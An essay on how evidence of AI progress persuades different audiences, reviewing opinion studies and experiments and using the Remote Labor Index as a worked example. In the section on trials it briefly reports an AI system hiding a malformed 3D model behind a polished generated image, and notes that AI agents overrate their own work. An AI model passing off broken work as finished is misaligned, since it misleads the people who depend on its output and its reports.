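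Gowers predicted in 2000 that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics within a century. Haggstrom's *A paradigm shift in mathematics* quotes him as saying that people could at first laugh off AI's solutions, because many were already in the literature, but that the laughter had gradually become quieter. Twice in 2026, a model solved at the first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on, and he found this unpleasant. Since he had long accepted the general claim, he was probably surprised by the timing.

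Peter Scholze, also a Fields medallist, called the Navier–Stokes announcement "some kind of PR" at a panel in Heidelberg a week later and said that he had never prompted a language model, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. His main objection was that people already can't understand all the mathematics they have, so producing more of it faster has little value. Stronger AI would make this problem worse unless it also helped people understand the results.

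Hairer's colleagues on First Proof were already saying in February that research involves choosing the big questions and working out how to approach them, as well as proving results. They tested proofs because proofs are easier to grade. Mathematicians who make this distinction now therefore didn't invent it to explain away the later results.

Hairer's own claim about new ideas is harder to judge. One of OpenAI's results in October was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that its proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but his first impression of the full proof was that it was completely different. Goldberg, writing before the full proof, doubted that AI would ever supply the key ideas for further progress. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, written after it, a mathematician with 45 years' experience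 still thought current models would have been unable to formulate the right questions in at least one important case, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans.

One respondent to the early-career survey still called AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and capable only of plagiarism, and suspected that mathematicians who praised it were crediting it with their own work. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes proof before the survey opened, so even a major result in a person's own field doesn't persuade everyone. The charge of plagiarism is hard to reconcile with the October release, which included solutions to problems with no previously known solution.

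### Whether evidence from one's own field persuades

Such evidence should be persuasive to mathematicians, because they know how hard a problem is, perhaps from having failed to solve it, and can check the answer. Someone outside the field who hears that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem may not see how that differs from passing an exam. Tsimerman told the Heidelberg panel that the result hadn't informed people about AI's capabilities as it should have, and even among mathematicians much of the discussion was about OpenAI's conduct.

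But the mathematicians who changed their minds had also seen unusually strong evidence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis should change anyone's beliefs about AI more than an essay predicting rapid progress. If Goldberg had seen AI make an equally important discovery in chemistry, she might have been just as impressed. People who change their minds are more likely than others to write about it and to interest journalists. Public statements therefore can't show how common such changes were.

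A proper test would need earlier measurements of the same people and a comparison field. Suppose researchers had asked mathematicians and chemists in April how likely AI was to outperform the best scientists in most fields by 2035, and both groups said 20%. In December the mathematicians say 50% and the chemists 33%. The mathematicians' odds have quadrupled, from 1:4 to 1:1, while the chemists' have doubled, from 1:4 to 1:2. The chemists' change shows roughly how much the year's news affected scientists in general, and the mathematicians moved twice as far.

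Even then, mathematicians might have heard more about the results or be more willing to change their minds. To rule out these explanations, researchers could randomly assign mathematicians and chemists to read about a breakthrough in mathematics, an equally impressive one in chemistry, or a general argument for rapid progress. If people find evidence from their own field especially persuasive, mathematicians should respond more to the mathematics breakthrough and chemists to the chemistry one.

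Researchers would also have to ask about AI in other fields, because someone persuaded about AI in mathematics may not be persuaded about it elsewhere. Understanding AI notes that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Some young mathematicians had already drawn a much broader conclusion. One told Brandenberger and colleagues that worrying about mathematicians' jobs felt like being a dinosaur who worries that the incoming meteor's shadow will spoil a trip to the beach. The survey didn't establish whether AI's results in mathematics or general arguments about risk had persuaded them.

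## Experiments that test what changes people's minds

When researchers give people information about AI, opinions usually shift by less than ten percentage points. One team surveyed some participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect. Two of the experiments compared graduates with non-graduates and found mostly similar responses, though modest differences would have been hard to detect. Only one experiment compared students of different subjects, and its questions were about their future pay rather than AI.

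Most of these studies give information to randomly chosen participants, which is an advantage over opinion surveys and the accounts of mathematicians who changed their minds. If the informed group then answers differently from the other participants, the information is very probably the reason.

### Forecasts with a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing. The forecast date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated policies such as retraining and a universal basic income.

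The study's abstract, in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for the policies. The three forecasts, when pooled, did raise concern about unemployment, but not support for the policies. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the university's news article, describes the rise as modest. It adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself, perhaps because it seemed more credible than the nearer dates. Neither account reports a difference by education.

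Bayes' rule shows how credibility could have this effect. If a listener gives a forecaster an even chance of being reliable, so that a forecast triples the listener's odds, a forecast of human-level AI by 2026 raises the listener's estimate from 2% to only 6%, while a forecast of it by 2060 raises the estimate from 40% to 67%. After hearing the forecasts, the listener should also think the first forecaster only 4% likely to be reliable and the second 44% likely.

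Menon and Zhang did not test this explanation, which would have required asking people how believable they found each forecast. The explanation also doesn't show why the 2060 forecast raised worry about job loss within the next decade more than the 2026 forecast did, as reported in ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Someone who believed the 2060 date would have little reason to worry about the next ten years. A sober forecast may have made people take the subject more seriously, or the result may be due to chance, since the study compared three dates on several questions.

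Menon and Zhang found that a brief forecast from unnamed experts had little effect, and they call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Their study doesn't show that people would ignore better evidence, though. People who ignored the 2026 forecast were also right about jobs, since AI had still had no large effect on employment when Todd reviewed the record that October.

### Political statements and petitions

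Battiston and colleagues measured willingness to act as well as opinions. Of the 11,418 people in their three-country study, 3,304 read no speech, and the rest read a short one by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and lower wages, and the balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

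| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No clear change |

The speeches tended to move people who had started out on the other side, partly because the question allowed only a yes or no answer. Someone who already wanted politicians to intervene couldn't say yes more strongly after a pessimistic speech. None of the speeches significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs.

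For the petition measure, Battiston and colleagues offered participants an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic petition on Change.org. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% did, so a stated intention can be a poor guide to action. The link came at the very end of the survey, which probably put some people off. The researchers also couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the table shows effects only on what people said they would do.

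About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80). With about 750 people per group, the margin of error for a difference is roughly 5 points, so most of the pessimistic speech's effect must have faded, but a small remainder could have gone unnoticed. The American election and the collapse of the German government also happened in between.

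A degree made no clear difference to the speeches' effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic speech lowered willingness by 3.2 points among the 3,883 university graduates, almost the same as in the whole sample. The balanced speech lowered it by 2.2 points among graduates and 3.5 overall, but the graduates' figures have a margin of error of about 4 points. The researchers also found no significant differences between people who knew little about AI and automation and people who knew more.

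How carefully people read could matter more. When the researchers kept only participants who made fewer than three mistakes on the questions about the speech, the optimistic speech's effect on willingness to sign doubled to 6.4 points. Less educated people were also more likely to give up at those questions. If graduates read more carefully, they could respond more to an argument in an experiment because more of them took it in.

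In three experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or described its benefits. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, the catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. Hoes concluded in a University of Zurich statement that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms.

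People can also change a belief without changing what they do. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) reports an experiment that gave German tax advisers information about automation. The advisers updated their beliefs, but this had no detectable effect on their hiring plans or on the vacancies they posted between April and August 2025. The estimate rules out an increase of more than half a percentage point in vacancy posting. The study covered only one profession, so it can't show whether others would have reacted differently.

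### Using AI instead of reading about it

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) tested whether first-hand experience of AI changes opinions. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% said they never used them. Everyone improved an email about a workplace dispute, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complex text. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for these tasks and told the rest not to. The survey took about half an hour, and participants answered the questions about AI straight after the tasks.

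The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They were also 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were no more likely to expect AI to take their jobs. The researchers had predicted that using AI would make people more negative about it and more afraid for their jobs.

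These are mainly changes in attitude, and the evidence supports some of them better than others. Getting useful help with an email is a good reason to expect AI to be useful. But a 2023 chatbot would have been about as helpful whether or not much more capable systems will be dangerous, so using one provides little evidence either way about threats to humanity. Participants who became less worried about such threats probably changed their views more than the experience justified.

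Graduates' and non-graduates' attitudes moved in the same direction. The effects looked stronger among graduates, but not by enough to rule out chance. The two groups differed most clearly on whether they were likely to lose a job to someone with better technological skills. Among non-graduates, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought this likely, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%, a difference that could be chance. Non-graduates who worked without ChatGPT were also less supportive than graduates of unemployment benefits, job guarantees and training, while the views of those who used it were statistically indistinguishable from graduates' views. Haslberger and colleagues consider this convergence suggestive until someone repeats the study with a larger sample.

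Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Anelli and co-authors that comes closer than a generic email task to giving people evidence from their own field. Workers watched videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for traditional redistribution. To find out whether the match mattered, researchers would also have to show some workers a video about a different occupation.

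### A public talk at Harvard

The event at Harvard in March 2026 is one of the few cases in which researchers asked people for a probability of disaster before and after they heard a full argument for AI risk. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after the event.

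The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.3, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the shift because people chose from seven ranges and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median couldn't fall between those two values.

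| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less about the arguments changed their estimates more. Familiarity was not significantly correlated with initial estimates, so different starting points probably don't explain this pattern. Careless answering doesn't explain it well either, because it should have lowered some of the 15 near-newcomers' estimates as well as raising others. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to some people, while others had already taken them into account. If so, an expert whose estimate didn't change at the event may have been just as receptive when they first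 heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

Self-rated familiarity is a weak measure, and respondents gave their ratings only after the event. Someone who found the talk surprising may have decided that they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also reports no significant differences between the 25 people affiliated with academia and the other 64. With so few academics, that comparison could have missed even a fairly large difference, and it did not separate academics by field.

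Without a control group, the study can't show how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Some may also change their answer because they have had longer to think. In a better study, half of the people who wanted to attend, chosen at random, could have gone to a talk on an unrelated subject.

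Even with a lottery like that, the audience would still have chosen to come. They were already far more worried than AI researchers before the talk, and people who find the idea ridiculous probably stayed at home. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If many of them left because they were unimpressed, the average shift among everyone who came was smaller than the one measured. There was no later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares, who wrote the paper and appeared on stage, acknowledge the self-selection, the social pressure and the small number of experts.

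### A chatbot that argues about AI risk

Samin (2025), in *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, describes a chatbot designed to convince people that AI could kill everyone. It asks users to rate how helpful a message was, from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". The 24 ratings had a median of 5 and an average of 4.46.

These 24 ratings are very weak evidence of persuasion. The scale combines helpfulness with persuasion, but a message can be helpful without changing anybody's mind. One person who gave a zero explained that they were already convinced, so the lowest rating doesn't necessarily mean disagreement. Samin reports no comparison group and no estimates of risk from before and after the conversation. People who disliked the chatbot may also have left without rating it. The ratings also don't show how education or field affects the response.

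Researchers have tested persuasive chatbots far more thoroughly on other subjects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people each talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A similarly large experiment on AI risk could include enough people from each field of study to compare the fields.

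### Students of different subjects

Only one of these experiments reports separate results by degree subject. Huseynov (2023), in *ChatGPT and the Labor Market*, studied 716 American students, about 35% of whom were in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The students first estimated their chance of earning more than $59,600 in their first job, the median for new graduates. They then read one of two versions of a magazine article, in which ChatGPT would either improve workers' abilities and boost the economy or destroy well-paid creative and analytical jobs. Afterwards, they estimated their chance again. The experiment took about four minutes.

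Confidence fell after both the good and the bad news, but more after the bad. A student who started at 60% would typically have ended at about 54% after bad news and 58% after good news. Expected salaries hardly changed.

Huseynov then compared how far each group moved with how far it should have moved under Bayes' rule. He had told students that a fact-checking service scored the magazine 76%, and he treated this as the probability that the article pointed in the right direction. That gives a likelihood ratio of 0.76 divided by 0.24, or about 3.2. The other figures in the table follow from his regression results.

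| Article | STEM students | Other students | Bayesian benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news multiplied the odds by | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Bad news divided the odds by | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

STEM students reacted about equally to both versions, while other students reacted much more strongly to bad news. The difference between the two groups' reactions to bad news is a little larger than chance would usually produce. But three features of the analysis make it unreliable:

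- It left out 240 of the 716 students, because it excluded anyone who moved in the "wrong" direction, such as those who lost confidence after good news.
- It counted a stated certainty of 100% as 99.999%. A student who went from 100% to 90% therefore divided their odds by about 11,000, compared with 1.5 for a student who went from 60% to 50%. A few very confident students could have had a large influence on the results.
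- Students who were not male also reacted more to bad news than to good, so part of the difference between subjects may be a difference between genders.

The benchmark is also doubtful because it treats a fact-checker's score for a magazine as the probability that an article about the whole economy correctly predicts one student's salary. Students who changed their beliefs less than the benchmark may have been right to do so.

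Even if the difference is real, it doesn't show that students outside STEM are more receptive to arguments about AI. The pessimistic version said that AI would replace jobs requiring creative skills, and an English student could reasonably conclude that this applied to them more than to an engineer. Both students could have changed their view of AI's abilities by the same amount and drawn different conclusions about their own pay. Huseynov did not ask students what they thought AI could do, so the results can't rule this out.

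### What a comparison of fields would need

None of these experiments compares how people from different academic fields respond to an argument about AI progress. Most couldn't have done so reliably even if the researchers had asked all participants what they studied.

Suppose an experiment gives information to half of its 1,000 participants, and about half of all participants answer yes to the main question. The margin of error for the information's effect is about 6 points. If half the participants have degrees, the margin for the difference in effect between graduates and non-graduates is twice as large, about 12 points. Even if the information moved graduates by 10 points and didn't move anyone else, the difference might not be statistically significant. If the participants were split evenly among ten fields of study, the margin for the effect within a single field would be about 20 points.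 The UK experiment with ChatGPT had about 1,000 participants, so its similar results for graduates and non-graduates are only weak evidence that education doesn't matter.

Researchers can recruit specialists and the public for the same experiment. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave 525 AI researchers and a sample of the public the same imaginary scenario, in which a company's AI had developed feelings. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the company had safeguards to prevent the AI from suffering, that it had none, or nothing about safeguards. Across the two samples, answers differed by about one point on a five-point scale between those told there were safeguards and those told there were none. Although the scenario was imaginary, researchers could use the same design to test an argument for rapid AI progress.

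Several registered trials may soon provide better evidence about students. In *Adapting to AI*, researchers plan to give undergraduates at a large American state university either information about how generative AI has changed various occupations or unrelated information. They will ask about majors and job expectations before and after, and link the answers to university records. The registration runs until 2036, so they could see whether an immediate change in beliefs leads to a change of major. They could also compare students by their major before the trial, although the outcomes concern careers rather than AI's capabilities.

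Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, plan to randomly assign 1,500 people to one of three short video lessons in economics. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the third covers an unrelated theorem. Participants will then answer questions about jobs, incomes and policy. Random assignment avoids the selection effects that complicate comparisons between economists and other people, but a short video teaches far less than a degree.

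## Communicating AI progress to different audiences

Most advice on explaining AI progress comes from people's experience of arguing about it, not from experiments. Many speakers start by giving a doubtful listener more facts. This helps if the listener lacks them, but research on other scientific subjects suggests that people often disagree for different reasons.

### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that people reject a scientific claim mainly because they lack information, so that teaching them the science should bring them round. A press release, the National Academies' *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* (2016), calls this widely held model wrong. The National Academies are an American body that advises on science. They list their reasons in *Science Literacy and Science Communication*, a summary of two longer reports:

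- People who know more science are slightly more favourable to science in general, but the link is weak.
- A person's attitude to science in general doesn't always predict their attitude to a specific topic, such as vaccines.
- Knowledge of science is only weakly correlated with what people do.
- Many audiences already understand what scientists are telling them, but disagree or act differently because of their own goals, needs and values.

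In disputes over climate change and genetically modified food, people who demonstrably know the science can still take opposite sides.

Information can still help. At the Harvard event, the people who knew least about the risk arguments changed their estimates most. A speaker can tell someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 what AI can do now. Information may help less with a teacher who wants students to write their own essays, because that teacher may already know the relevant facts.

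The deficit model also assumes that the speaker is right. This assumption is fairly safe when a climate scientist explains measured temperatures, but forecasts of AI progress have often been wrong. The listener may also know something the speaker doesn't, such as how long it takes to build a power plant.

Rejecting the model doesn't establish what to do instead. *Exploring the challenges of science communication*, a review in Physics Today, criticized the second of the two reports for including too little about how researchers can communicate effectively. The National Academies themselves wrote that the various approaches needed far more research.

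### Six pieces of advice

The table sets six common suggestions beside the closest evidence for each.

| Advice | Closest evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which premise the listener rejects | Rethink Priorities' survey of people who disagreed with a warning | Whether answering the stated objection changes minds |
| Use examples from the listener's own work | Anelli and co-authors' videos of AI doing workers' own tasks, and mathematicians' accounts | Whether an example from another field would work as well |
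| Let people try current systems | Haslberger and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT | What it does to beliefs about pace |
| Choose a messenger from the listener's field | Gates's pilot study of what researchers liked to read | Whether the same argument persuades more from that person |
| Separate capability from risk | AI Impacts' surveys, in which timelines shortened but fear of disaster didn't grow | Whether separating them helps |
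| State uncertainty | Menon and Zhang's experiment with three forecast dates | Whether admitting uncertainty makes a forecast more credible |

Only the ChatGPT and video experiments come close to testing the advice. The rest is mostly practitioners' opinion, though some of it is well reasoned.

A speaker who finds the premise a listener disputes can avoid arguing for what the listener already accepts. If a listener thinks a conclusion depends on three independent steps, with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%, they should give the conclusion a probability of about 7%. Convincing them completely of the first step would raise that only to 8%, while raising the third step to 50% would bring it to 36%. This approach can fail if the objection people state isn't their real one. A speaker who rebuts one objection after another may also sound adversarial.

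Listeners can judge AI's output for themselves when the examples come from their own work. But AI's abilities are uneven, so a single example is a poor guide to AI in general. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that models took minutes to do some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game. The speaker also has to understand the listener's field well enough to choose a fair example.

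### What specialists said about AI safety pitches

In *What Do AI Safety Pitches Not Get About Your Field?*, posted in September 2022, a_e_r (2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do the most good they can, where conversations about AI safety had got stuck for them. a_e_r, who had a background in psychology, wrote that they had taken much longer to take the subject seriously because people promoting AI safety couldn't answer basic questions about cultural intelligence and social evolution. About a dozen people replied, all before ChatGPT came out.

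The user aogara thought that claims of double-digit GDP growth were dubious, made people with short timelines less credible and would particularly put off economists. aogara took AI risk seriously and was open to short timelines, but wanted people to forecast catastrophe instead of GDP. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that he too rejected forecasts that a better version of today's AI would bring unprecedented growth, but he thought "all bets are off" once AI was like a new intelligent species arriving on the planet.

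The two positions are compatible, because aogara didn't say what growth such a species would bring. A speaker can tell an economist what AI would have to be able to do before growth of 10% a year became plausible. Karger and colleagues' later survey supports aogara's view of what most economists expect, but it doesn't show that hearing a higher growth figure makes them dismiss the rest of an argument.

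aogara also called this more of a disagreement than a communication problem. If a speaker believes in double-digit growth but the argument doesn't need it, leaving it out is reasonable. Denying it to an economist who asks would be dishonest.

Some other disputes were about what words meant. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, complained that AI researchers treat "general intelligence" as a mental faculty, when psychologists use the term for a statistical measure of how people differ. He thought this led people to imagine superintelligence as a person with an IQ of 900. Another user quoted Stuart Russell's definition, which says that something is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Miller agreed that this was close to one of the meanings psychologists use, so a definition at the start might have prevented the argument.

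A philosopher similarly complained that pitches switched between a weak sense of "agency", in which a system models the world and carries out plans, and a stronger one that involves flexible action towards goals. The weak sense is easy to satisfy but, in the philosopher's view, doesn't justify much worry.

Other objections were about how the world works:

- **Anthropology:** People often say that AI will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. One user objected that humans gained power through slowly accumulated culture, not a sudden improvement in their brains. Miller answered that human brains are three times the mass of chimpanzees' and have evolved abilities such as language.
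- **Chip design:** One user had seen the width of lines on a chip shrink by a factor of 200 in 40 years. At a factor of 1.4 each time, that took about 16 rounds, and each one needed a great deal of money and effort. The user concluded that nobody should extend an exponential trend without asking what drives it and what will stop it.
- **Engineering:** Engineers build things by trading off constraints, so they distrust arguments that skip the boring details.
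- **Materials science:** Sam Elder, who used machine learning to discover materials, said better algorithms were rarely what held the work back.

In reply to Elder's objection, Charles He said that AI safety arguments use "intelligence" more broadly, to describe a system that would go on to clean the data, deal with suppliers and take over role after role in the company. Elder answered that if "algorithm" covers everything everyone in a company does, then better algorithms are always the bottleneck, but the claim is meaningless. Elder is right that a broad enough definition makes the claim true by definition. It becomes meaningful if the speaker says which jobs AI will be able to do and by when.

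The people who replied were already reading a forum where AI safety is a common topic, so the discussion lists objections that specialists raise but doesn't measure how common those objections are.

### Trials, messengers and uncertainty

In an experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI and less worried about threats to humanity. People who discuss AI online often suggest that sceptics try a current system, reasoning that a demonstration needs less trust than a description. A speaker who hoped to convey danger this way would have achieved the opposite with these participants.

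Trying a free chatbot for ten minutes can also lead someone to underrate AI. In its July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each system much more to work with, including up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised its work. But a trial can make AI look better than it is. One system, asked to redesign a bathroom, used an image generator to produce a good-looking picture because its 3D model was malformed. Only someone who opened the 3D file would have noticed. A listener should therefore choose a task whose result they can check properly.

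The case for using messengers from the listener's own field is that they know its vocabulary and seem less likely to be selling something. Machine-learning researchers did prefer texts by people in their field. However, a campaigner can nearly always find a specialist who agrees. Suppose 100 economists have studied a claim, and each has an independent 5% chance of endorsing it even if it is false. The chance that at least one will endorse it is over 99%, so a single endorsement that the campaigner sought out is almost no evidence. A survey of all 100 would be much more informative.

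Discussing AI's capabilities separately from its risks lets listeners accept what AI can do without feeling committed to a conclusion about extinction. dvd's students, for instance, granted that AI had progressed since GPT-2 but dismissed the risk arguments as science fiction. The two topics can't be fully separated, because most risk arguments assume very capable systems. Speakers who hide that they are leading up to an argument about risk may also lose listeners' trust when they make it.

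Stating uncertainty should protect a speaker's credibility if a forecast turns out wrong. Menon and Zhang varied the dates of their forecasts but not the stated confidence, so their experiment doesn't test this. The National Academies list uncertainty among the things scientists still need to learn to communicate.

Vague hedging is unhelpful because it makes a claim hard to test. "AI could transform office work within a few years" is compatible with almost any outcome. "I think there is a 30% chance that AI will pass nine-tenths of this test by the end of 2027" also expresses uncertainty, but it is specific enough for events to count against it.

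### An example: the Remote Labor Index

AI has recently become much better at doing whole projects, judging by the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance work. In October 2025, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best system completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026 the record was 15.8%. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the next day the model led the index with 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Those percentages correspond to 6, 38 and 99 of the 240 projects.

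The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index from work that professionals had already done, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs, sound effects and data analysis. Half of them took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

For each project, the AI system gets the same written brief and files that the professional had. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass, so a system gets no credit for a nearly finished film.

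The four listeners below are illustrations. People within a field differ, and any of these listeners might ask any of the questions.

A machine-learning researcher could reasonably ask how much of the rise comes from better models, since some of it comes from better tools. The Center for AI Safety moved to stronger software for running the models and found that adding the critic improved results. It also gave the July leader, Fable 5, a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models it tested then. Whole systems improved a great deal, but nobody has published how much each part contributed.

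The same researcher might suspect that companies had trained their models on the test. Mazeika and colleagues made only ten projects public, so training on those could add at most about four percentage points to a model's score. They kept the other 230 private, and nobody can find the project descriptions by searching online. Companies can still train on similar freelance work, which may raise scores more than it raises general ability.

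In the original study, judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they can tell good work from bad now that many projects pass. Nearly every project failed in that study, and two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex. Replacing the judges with AI doesn't solve the problem, because an automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built gave two new models scores two to three times too high.

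An economist would probably want to know whether AI can now do 41% of remote work, and the index doesn't show that it can. Mazeika and colleagues covered 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Their score also counts a cheap logo and an expensive animation equally. In October 2025 the leading system passed 2.5% of the projects, but those accounted for only 1.2% of the total price.

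A high score doesn't guarantee that a business will save money. If a system cost $150 for each project and succeeded at 41.3% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $363, before counting the cost of checking which results are acceptable. That is more than the median project's price of $200 but less than the average of $633. Fable 5.2 may cost less than $150 per project, so the calculation is only an illustration.

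AI looks less impressive when tested on real workplace tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI on tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group. The two leading models averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Hong and colleagues point out that many benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, which helps explain why scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. The index avoids some of that problem by using human judges, but its freelance projects still come with complete briefs, unlike much office work.

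The economist might then ask whether people will find other work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, treats this as a question of whether AI's abilities will grow faster than the work in which people keep a comparative advantage, meaning work they do well relative to AI. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI differs from earlier machines. A calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do their next jobs, whereas a system with general skills might. We can't answer this question from the index, because all its projects are existing kinds of work.

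A humanities scholar may care more about who decided what counts as good work. The judges took a client's point of view and assessed each result as a whole, because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look amateurish. That standard is sensible for an advertisement, but a client can be satisfied with an essay on the French Revolution that misinterprets its sources. In the index, AI did well at writing reports, which is relevant to scholars who take commissions, but the index provides little evidence about archival research or literary interpretation.

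The scholar could also ask whether the people whose work made this possible were paid. Freelancers agreed to sell their past projects to the researchers for an average of $41 each. Neither those payments nor a higher score shows whether AI companies paid the artists and writers whose work trained the models.

Someone without a degree might ask, "Will it take my job?" The answer depends on the job, not the listener's education. The index includes no physical work, so it tells a plumber or care worker almost nothing about their prospects. A self-taught logo designer should take it seriously, since making images is among the things AI does best. The designer may also understand the projects better than the economist. The 41% figure is not the chance that any of these workers will lose their job.

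A listener with no technical background needs the same facts as anyone else, stated in clear terms. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, written for such readers, explained the index as a test of whether AI can automate real computer-based projects. If the listener asks whether they can trust AI with a job, an honest speaker would say that even the best system failed more than half the projects, and that AI agents tend to overrate their own work.

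### Informing and persuading

A speaker who wants to inform tries to help listeners judge a claim for themselves, while one who wants to persuade aims for a particular conclusion. The same person can do both honestly, but the two aims favour different facts. For example, "the score rose sixteenfold in about a year" and "the best AI fails most freelance projects" are both true of the index. An informative speaker gives both facts, but a persuasive one will choose the first to alarm an audience or the second to reassure it.

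The Center for AI Safety mixed measurement with forecast when it announced the November score. Welingelichte Kringen reports that the center said the score was doubling every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The first statement fairly describes the past year, in which the score doubled about four times. The second is a forecast, as the Dutch report points out. The doubling can't continue for long, because a score of 41% can double only once more before it reaches the limit of 100%. Even a perfect score wouldn't show how well AI does the kinds of remote work that the index excludes.

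Some methods of persuasion would work equally well for a false claim. A campaigner could repeat a warning until it felt familiar, or use a listener's fear of surveillance to win support for an unrelated policy. A teacher could rely on students wanting good grades. These methods may change what people say or even believe, but they don't give anyone a better reason to believe the claim, as showing them a result they can check would.

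Overstated forecasts can do harm even when the speaker means well. People may act on them, as a medical student might have by deciding against radiology after Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the field. Overstated forecasts also make later warnings less credible. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or bad, and that good forecasters' predictions come true 80% of the time and bad ones' 30%. After one failed prediction, the listener should think the forecaster only 22% likely to be good. Understating forecasts isn't a safe alternative, because that can also lead people to choose the wrong training.

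Critics such as Crockett object that talk of AI's abilities serves company marketing, and some Americans suspect the same of AI leaders' warnings. AI companies do have a commercial interest in such talk. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the launch of Fable 5.2 as just the momentum Anthropic would have hoped for before selling shares to the public. A speaker who quotes the 41.3% figure should mention that the company behind the model stands to gain from it.

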